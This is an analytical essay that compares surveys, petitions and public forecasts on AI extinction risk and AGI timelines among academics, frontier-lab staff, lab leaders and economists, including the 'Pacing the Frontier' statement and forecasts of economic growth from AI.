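University College London (UCL) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, and its results seem at first to contradict those of AI Impacts. The survey asked researchers an open question about what worried them most, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came up in 10.6%, other misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and the effect on jobs in 7.1%. The share for existential risk was about the same in universities and companies.

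The UCL team asked people what worried them most about AI, while AI Impacts asked for the probability that it would eventually cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. A researcher might put that probability at 5% and see a 95% chance that fake videos will damage elections within five years. She would tell AI Impacts 5%, but she would tell UCL that misinformation worries her most, because it is almost certain and has already begun. If every researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and UCL would report that nobody's greatest worry was existential risk.

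A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could also have named it as her main worry. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 400 million deaths, which is far worse than damaged elections. Someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths would name extinction even at a probability well below 5%. But most people don't do this multiplication when a survey asks what worries them, so the UCL result tells us little about the probabilities researchers would give. Someone who put extinction at 20% might still have written about unemployment.

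AI Impacts' own respondents show the same combination of views. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven troubling scenarios for the next thirty years, the spread of false information ranked highest, and 86% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Yet 58% gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. These percentages add up to 144%, so at least roughly 44% of researchers must have held both views. The figure is approximate because only a random subset saw the list of scenarios.

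The figure of 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, says that it involved subjective judgement. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. If all four categories are counted as worries about powerful AI escaping human control, the total could be as high as 10.4%, about level with malicious use. It is probably a little lower, because some answers count in more than one category (the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%).

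AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own 2023 survey, and says that the UCL team apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but the low response rate does make it harder to know whom the answers represent. Karanam gives no separate figures for universities and companies. If a quarter of the answers came from companies, a difference of up to about 1.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the two groups would have looked consistent even if their true figures were 3% and 4%.

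### Smaller surveys and a set of interviews

Surveys of similar researchers with almost the same question can differ by 3 percentage points for reasons other than employer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports forecasts from 296 researchers, surveyed in 2019, who had presented at two of the same conferences. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with the 5% that AI Impacts found in 2016 and again in 2022.

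In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language-processing researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. The margin of error for a sample that size is about 5 points, before allowing for the 95% of the target population who didn't take part. The answers are also hard to convert into probabilities, because someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5% might or might not call it plausible.

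Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, in which 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. In their own survey, which included company staff, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The two surveys worded their questions differently, but professors alone don't look much more pessimistic than the field as a whole.

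The audience at the Harvard event included 25 people from academia and 64 from outside it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports no significant difference between the two groups in their catastrophe estimates or in how much the event changed those estimates. But only 23 of the 64 non-academics worked in a scientific field, and some of the others were retired. The groups were also so small that the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations or more.

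*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 in-depth interviews with experts, found a clearer divide on the narrower question of whether AI will soon improve itself. Researchers at frontier labs regularly discussed such scenarios with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to, while academics were consistently sceptical. The study suggests that the divide may reflect both the labs' closeness to the newest systems and a difference in culture. With only 25 interviews, it can't show how large the divide is across the profession.

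In a related question in 2023, AI Impacts described an argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The published breakdowns by workplace don't cover this question, so they can't be used to check the interviews.

The interviews and the surveys may both be right. Academics and company staff could disagree about self-improving AI and still give similar estimates of catastrophe, for different reasons. Or the divide may be between a few frontier labs and everyone else. AI Impacts' "industry" group includes researchers at any kind of company, and if most of them think like professors, their answers would mask different views at the leading labs.

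## What frontier-lab staff say

As of December 2026, no published survey appears to have asked a random sample of frontier-lab staff for a catastrophe estimate or a timeline. Such a survey could show whether their views differ from those of other researchers. LEAP's 20 members from five leading companies are too few to show this.

Such a survey wouldn't need many respondents. If an independent body drew 400 names at random from a lab's staff list and 240 of them answered anonymously, it could estimate the share of staff who put the chance of extinction above 10% to within about 6 percentage points, non-response bias aside. The main obstacle is that only the companies have the lists. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, includes a survey of researchers at one stage of its plan for a conditional walkout and suggests covering seven American and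 Chinese labs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends asking AI experts in both countries which risks they believe in, and predicts contradictory answers.

For now the evidence consists of two small surveys, a petition and the public statements of individuals.

### Two early surveys

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The recipients were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38%) replied.

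The second question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30% and the mean 40%, with large differences by employer:

| Affiliation | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All named employers except MIRI (22 people, including OpenAI's) | 26% | 28% |
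| No affiliation given (17 people) | 35% | 45% |

The OpenAI figures come from a handful of people, since the 22 respondents were spread across OpenAI and three other organisations. All of them worked on long-term risk, so they can't represent the company's engineers. Nobody named DeepMind as an employer. The question also covered much more than extinction, and one respondent who answered 50% said a narrower reading would lower the figure to about 15%. The survey still shows that people who studied the same risk for a living could differ by more than 40 percentage points depending on where they worked.

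Conjecture, a London start-up that works on keeping AI systems under human control, surveyed its staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI getting out of control was 70%, rising to 80% when the question also covered deliberate misuse. Of the 18 who gave a date for AGI, most chose 2030 or 2035. They were probably influenced by the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users were predicting 2031 at the time.

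Conjecture has never been among the companies training the most capable models. One reader of the results also objected that its staff would have given much the same numbers whether or not AI was dangerous. Conjecture's founder reportedly put the chance of doom at around 90%, and people who agree with a founder are the most likely to apply for a job. The reader added that the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence.

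### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve too quickly for people to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

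The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On launch day, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list, which had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

Andrew Trask, whose figures the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces, compared that evening's signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

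| Employer | Signatures in saved copy | Signatures in Trask's count | LinkedIn headcount | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | – | – | – |

These rates are rough. LinkedIn headcounts include recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and they depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. The Google headcount seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The true rate at DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. Signatures that arrived later would raise all the rates a little. A rate for Meta would mean little, because most of its employees don't work on AI.

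OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing therefore didn't put employees of either company in conflict with their employer, although the 267 people who withheld their names may still have expected negative consequences.

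### Why a signature is not a probability

Seventy of the launch-day signatories added public comments, and their views differ widely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a planned attempt than an improvised one. An anonymous Google employee wanted more time for understanding "even if the risk is very low".

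It makes sense for all of these people to sign the same request. Suppose that someone puts the probability of a catastrophe at *p*, and thinks that the tools would prevent a fraction *r* of that risk. If the catastrophe would kill *L* people, and the tools have drawbacks that she considers as bad as *C* deaths, she should support them whenever:

***p* × *r* × *L* > *C***

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and the tools would prevent a tenth of the risk but have drawbacks as bad as 100,000 deaths, then anyone who puts the risk above 0.0125% should sign, including someone who puts it at 50%. A signature therefore shows at most that a person's estimate is above some low threshold, which differs from person to person.

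The statement's wording also makes the signatures harder to interpret, because it never mentions extinction. thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security breaches or to machines that wipe out humanity. A petition that named extinction would have attracted fewer signatures, but each would have been better evidence of what the signatory believed.

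We can infer even less from a missing signature. An employee may not have heard about the statement in time, may distrust the US government or may never sign petitions. Only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had signed by the end of the first day, although the request was milder than the slowdown that more than half of AI researchers favoured in the survey Sandle reported. Lab staff and the surveyed researchers are different populations, but many staff who didn't sign would probably have agreed with the request.

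The average estimate among all of a company's staff could therefore lie anywhere in a wide range. Suppose that the 9.8% of Anthropic employees who signed give extinction a 20% chance on average. The company's mean would be 3.8% if their colleagues average 2%, and 20% if their colleagues also average 20%.

### Differences between companies

Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. This fits what Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt they had to win the race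 because nobody else would act as responsibly.

A threefold difference in signing rates doesn't require a threefold difference in worry, because a small shift in average concern can produce a large difference in the share of people at the extreme. If concern were normally distributed with the same spread at each company, and everyone above a fixed level signed, Anthropic's average would be about 0.55 standard deviations above OpenAI's and 0.8 above Google's. The 0.55 gap is still several times the gap between professions that best fits the LEAP results, which was about 0.15.

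The difference probably reflects more than concern. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and its staff may have been more likely to hear about the statement from a colleague. Colleagues also influence each other's views, so five hundred signatures from one company are much weaker evidence than five hundred from people who reached the same conclusion separately.

### Safety staff and other staff

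No published figures compare the catastrophe estimates of safety staff with those of other employees at the same lab. The signatures are little help in making that comparison, because hundreds of signatories gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which could mean almost any technical job. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that safety researchers and people who build the models are both well represented on the list. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, signed because he thought a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society.

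Some of those worried about the pace do not work on safety. Coxon researched how to make models more capable. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon resigned that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure. However, those who publicly gave a numerical estimate that September were mostly safety researchers. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

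Nolan describes Hubinger's figure as close to the 10% that AI Impacts found in 2022 when it asked about humans losing control of AI. However, Hubinger meant the death of everyone within ten years, while AI Impacts' question set no deadline and also counted permanent disempowerment. The same person could therefore give 10% for AI Impacts' question and 1% for Hubinger's scenario without contradiction.

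Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Many senior people signed "Pacing the Frontier", but thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on the most prominent employees, which would produce the same pattern. In the wider field, Grace and colleagues found slightly less concern among the most experienced researchers. Marks's claim and this finding could both be true, because a senior employee at a young company may have only a few years' experience.

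Marks and Coxon are also reporting what they think their colleagues believe, and insiders can get this wrong. Four years before his 2021 survey, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent and drastic loss of value caused by unsolved safety problems. Of the 19 survey respondents who best fitted his description, 11 (58%) did, though he thought the field had changed since his prediction.

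### When lab leaders expect human-level AI

The heads of AI companies have made many more public forecasts than their employees have. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that AGI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

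In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help.

| Forecast or goal | Date | Position in December 2026 |
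|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Date passed, forecast wrong |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | September 2026 | Date passed, OpenAI says it met the goal |
| Amodei: powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Earliest date reached |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Due now |
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Still ahead |
| Clark: AI able to build its successor (60%) | End of 2028 | Still ahead |
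| Hassabis: AGI (50%) | 2030 | Still ahead |

Only Musk's forecast has clearly failed, and the others are hard to score. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement in early September that it had built its research intern, but OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Amodei's "as early as 2026" gives only the earliest date, so a later arrival would not prove him wrong.

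Part of Amodei's description has already come true. He expected powerful AI to prove unsolved theorems, and two days after the intern announcement OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. A quarter of LEAP's experts had given this a 30% chance or less of happening by 2040. On this question, lab leaders who expected fast progress were more accurate than the cautious experts, but a single proof doesn't show that they are also right about AI replacing most office workers.

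The LEAP experts forecast AGI decades later, with a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance by about 2057. Some of this gap comes from the definitions, since a system could do AI research well enough to build its successor but still do legal work poorly.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a forecast closer in subject to Clark's. In August 2025, experts and superforecasters gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Clark's 60% is far higher, but he was forecasting a different event, an AI that can build its successor, and he made his forecast nine months later, after rapid progress.

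Clark may have better information. He and a colleague at Anthropic compared how well the company's models and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Models released in 2025 won 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. But working at a lab can also mislead people. Anthropic's researchers estimated that the same model made them about four times as productive, which is likely too high according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

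### How dangerous lab leaders think AI is

In 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, TIME reported. They did not attach a probability to that risk. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, but that phrase could describe extinction, a dictatorship or something milder, and he gave no deadline. His estimate therefore doesn't show how far he disagrees with the LEAP experts, whose median estimate was a 2% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2050.

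Hubinger's estimate is easier to compare. His probability was at least five times the experts', even though his event was worse and had an earlier deadline. Part of the disagreement may be about how people would respond to early warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. "Pacing the Frontier" says the world still lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier down. Someone who agrees has less reason to expect that a warning would be enough.

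Lab leaders have also called for slower progress, some of them before Coxon resigned. Amodei and Hassabis both said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that they favoured a slower pace, though they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, however, describes several chief executives as suddenly calling for a slowdown after the resignation. In September, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. A New York Assembly member told Axios that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

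Coxon thinks lab leaders understate their fears in public. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, their published risk estimates are lower than their real ones. Their published timelines may also be shorter than the ones they believe, because short timelines help a company raise money.

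Even perfectly candid leaders would be unrepresentative of their staff. Someone who thought human-level AI was fifty years away would have had little reason to found a company to build it. An engineer may have joined the same company for the salary or an interesting technical problem, without a firm view on when AGI will arrive. Journalists also have more reason to report an executive who predicts extinction than one who expects nothing unusual. The three companies in Trask's count had about 26,000 employees in total, of whom at most a few dozen have published a probability or a date.

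## Economists and AI specialists

Some people in AI have suggested that it could raise economic growth far above the 2.4% a year that the US averaged from 2021 to 2025. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30% or more. But in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that economists and people who work on AI gave almost identical growth forecasts for 2030. Their forecasts differed widely only when respondents were told to assume very fast AI progress, and then mainly for the late 2040s.

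### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a grant from Open Philanthropy. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Unlike LEAP, the study gave prizes for the best written explanations and not for accuracy, so the experts had no financial reason to choose an accurate forecast over one that looked respectable.

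Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) finished the survey, and excluded 26 who didn't meet their criteria. The response rate was even lower in industry. According to one of the superforecasters, who blogs as Bayesian Investor (*FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts*, 2026), the organisers listed about 2,209 industry professionals, including some duplicates, and only 30 took part. He suspects that the company employees who expected least from AI were the most willing to spend a working day on a survey.

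The economists weren't typical of their profession either. Only two of the 69 came from the list of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners, and the sample was younger and more European than the group invited. Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented economists, but this changed the results little. They did not weight the AI specialists' answers, so those figures describe only the 52 specialists in the sample.

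### A gap that appears if AI progress is rapid

The survey used three scenarios for the end of 2030, similar to LEAP's. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%, so most expected AI to improve a great deal.

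Everyone then forecast economic growth four times: once overall, allowing for everything they believed, and once for each scenario, assuming that it came true. This table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth, overall and for the rapid scenario:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
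| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth was higher than most government and private forecasts. Eight of the nine that Karger and colleagues collected for the same years lay between 1.9% and 2.1%. But none of the groups forecast growth close to what Amodei or Aschenbrenner described, even when told to assume that machines would outperform people at most tasks.

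An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, while one growing at 5.3% doubles in about 13. That difference is large, but the specialists disagreed so much that their median is uncertain. A quarter of them forecast 3.1% or less and a quarter forecast 10% or more, while the middle half of economists' forecasts fell between 3% and 4.5%. A rough calculation from these quartiles puts the margin of error on the gap between the two medians at nearly two percentage points, about as large as the gap itself. The gap is probably real, though, because LEAP's panel showed a similar one when it answered an abridged version of the survey in February 2026, with medians of 4% for economists and 6% for industry and policy staff.

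Inside knowledge of unreleased models can't easily explain this gap. An engineer at a frontier lab may know better than an economist how soon rapid progress will come, but both groups in this survey were told to assume rapid progress, and they disagreed about what would happen next.

The specialists were also more pessimistic about how the gains would be shared. With rapid progress, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050 and workers to receive 40% of the economy's output, while the economists expected 6% and 45%. The specialists forecast a larger economy than the economists did but a lower median household income, $95,000 a year compared with $100,000.

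### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 percentage points, by the Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, to about 30 points, in a model by the research group Epoch AI. Cunningham, an economist, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters mostly differ over how capable AI will become, and would largely agree on the economic effects of any given level of ability.

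Karger and colleagues tested this idea on their own respondents and reached the opposite conclusion. They used a variance decomposition, which measures the variance of a set of forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean) and divides it among its sources.

Two hypothetical economists, A and B, both expect growth of 4% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. But A gives rapid progress a 30% chance and B only 10%, so A expects growth of 2.6% on average and B expects 2.2%. Each forecast is 0.2 percentage points from their mean of 2.4%, so the variance due to their disagreement about AI progress is 0.2² = 0.04.

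C and D agree that rapid AI progress has a 20% chance, but C expects growth of 5% with rapid progress and 2.5% without it, while D expects 3% and 1.5%. If progress is rapid, each forecast is 1 point from their mean of 4%, which gives a variance of 1. If it isn't, each is half a point from their mean of 2%, which gives 0.25. Weighting these variances by each scenario's probability gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40, ten times the variance that A and B's disagreement produced.

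People are also unsure of their own forecasts. Suppose all four think growth could easily turn out 1.5 points higher or lower than they expect in either scenario, which adds 1.5² = 2.25. Not knowing which scenario will happen adds about 0.6. The last column of this table shows the corresponding shares for the real economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

| Source of variance | A and B | C and D | Real economists |
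|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 2.25 | 2.25 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | 0.40 | 16.1% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 0.60 | 0.64 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.04 | 0 | 0.3% |

Among the real economists, disagreement about economic effects accounted for about fifty times as much variance as disagreement about AI. The pattern was similar in forecasts for the late 2040s, where the two accounted for 19.4% and 0.3% of the variance, and for every other outcome that Karger and colleagues examined, including unemployment and wealth inequality. Both kinds of disagreement were much smaller than the typical economist's uncertainty about her own forecast.

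The disagreement about AI comes out so small partly because of how the method defines it:

**variance in the probabilities × (average growth if rapid − average growth otherwise)²**

For A and B, this is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. The real economists thought rapid progress would add only about one point to growth by 2030, so how likely they thought it was had little effect on the result. If they had expected 20% growth with rapid progress and 2% without it, the same difference in probabilities as between A and B would have contributed 3.24, more than the total variance of the real forecasts (2.2). The result depends heavily on the average economist's belief that even very capable AI would change growth slowly, a belief that Amodei and Aschenbrenner reject.

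The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagreed most about the slow one. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The decomposition counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. Since economists expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, correcting this would raise the share attributed to disagreement about AI from 0.3% to roughly 2%. That is still far below 16%, so the conclusion about 2030 seems to hold.

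The decomposition is much less reliable for the 2040s, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Bayesian Investor gave rapid progress a 49% chance and moderate progress 48%, and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. He expected most human labour to be replaced in the 2030s under either scenario, with a difference of only a couple of years between them. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2031 could have given the two scenarios the same probabilities and forecast growth of 3% a year. The two forecasters would disagree about AI after 2030, but the decomposition would count this as a disagreement about economics.

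Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have pictured different abilities under the same label. They think this had little effect, because respondents' written explanations described the scenarios in broadly similar ways. They also excluded 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because those answers implied impossible probabilities.

Cunningham may also be right about a different group of people. He was comparing published forecasts that differ by a factor of more than 400, whereas few of those surveyed expected anything extreme. Acemoglu's estimate shows how much can depend on assumptions about AI. In Cunningham's summary of the calculation, AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost, so the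 total saving is about 1.2% of all labour costs. Since labour is only part of total costs, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. By contrast, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years, and arrive at growth of 18% a year and a fall in wages of about 85%.

But replacing Acemoglu's 4.6% with 100% in his formula would give a productivity gain of only about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year, which is far below 18%. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable here. The rest of the difference comes from how much each automated task saves, which is partly a question about AI, and from what happens when machines can build more machines, which is a question for economists, so neither side of Cunningham's distinction explains the whole range.

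### Lags, bottlenecks and base rates

The economists in the survey most often justified their modest forecasts by saying that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the delay at 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers. AI can read many medical images better than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device regulations, insurers' payment codes and liability for tumours the software misses.

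Others pointed to bottlenecks. If AI did a fifth of the economy's work for free and the rest cost the same as before, total costs would fall by a fifth, so the same resources could produce at most 25% more. Spread over ten years, that would raise growth by about 2.3 percentage points a year, after which growth would return to normal. The fifth done by AI couldn't get any cheaper, so any further growth would have to come from the other four-fifths. Acemoglu thinks much of the remaining work will be hard to automate because it lacks a clear measure of success. A tax return is either right or wrong, but it is hard to say what made a lesson for teenagers go well, so an AI system can only imitate an average teacher. The surveyed economists also mentioned shortages of electricity and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration.

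Both arguments rely on a base rate, the record of what has happened in similar cases. Earlier technologies made rich countries richer without permanently raising their growth rates, so a forecaster who treats AI as one more technology will expect it to do the same.

AI specialists and the economists who side with them reject the comparison with electricity because AI, unlike electricity, can do research and may automate the regulatory paperwork that slows its own adoption. Bayesian Investor adds that new companies staffed mostly by AI systems could replace existing firms without waiting for them to change. In his view, human-level AI would act like very rapid population growth, removing the labour shortage that has limited economic growth until now. Korinek disputes Acemoglu's division of tasks into easy and hard. He thinks difficulty varies continuously and expects AI to keep progressing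 to harder tasks.

The reply is strongest for the rapid scenario. Those who expect robots that can work in any factory, but still forecast 3.5% growth fifteen years later, need a reason why companies wouldn't build a great many of them. Regulation or public resistance might be one. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question. For the next few years, though, the economists' argument about lags has more support. AI Frontiers concluded in May 2026 that the economic data still favoured the sceptics, partly because AI use was below 10% in most sectors, according to census figures. Those figures don't show what will happen in the 2040s, the period for which the groups' forecasts differed most.

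### What economists say about catastrophe

Growth forecasts are weak evidence about catastrophe estimates. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that annual growth in 2045–2049 would be below 1.0%, and the median AI specialist a 10% chance that it would be below 2.3%. Taken literally, neither forecast allows for a 10% chance that the economy is collapsing in those years. But the specialists included people who study the dangers of AI for a living, so it is more likely that both groups set extinction aside when forecasting GDP. Some economists did mention in their written explanations that existential risk might reduce growth.

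Polls of economists have mostly asked about other subjects. According to Karger and colleagues, the Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent US economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Economists may be less worried than AI researchers. In Karger and colleagues' own survey, about 56% of the economists supported spending 0.4% of GDP a year on a "Manhattan Project" to speed up AI research, whereas more than half of the AI researchers in the survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop frontier AI. This evidence is indirect, because the questions were very different and an economist could think that a government project would be safer than a race between companies.

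Economists have written more about what society should do if the risk is real. They usually take the probability of extinction from elsewhere and model whether the benefits justify it. In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) considered an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (logarithmic utility), Jones found that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking. If well-being has an upper limit, only a far smaller risk is acceptable.

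A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's consumption is worth 4.5 and death is worth 0. With logarithmic utility, a year at *c* times today's consumption is worth 4.5 + ln *c*. With a common, more risk-averse formula, it is worth 5.5 − 1/*c*, which never exceeds 5.5. If AI would make people 20 times richer, a year is worth 7.5 under the first formula and 5.45 under the second. The highest acceptable risk is the one at which the gamble is worth as much as refusing it. For logarithmic utility, that is 1 − 4.5/7.5, or 40%.

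| Consumption without AI | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, more risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 40% | 17% |
| Grows fivefold anyway | 18% | 3% |

The bottom row illustrates a point from *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which adds growth without AI to Jones's model. The paper finds a weaker case for taking large risks, because people who will be five times richer even without AI have less to gain from taking them and more to lose.

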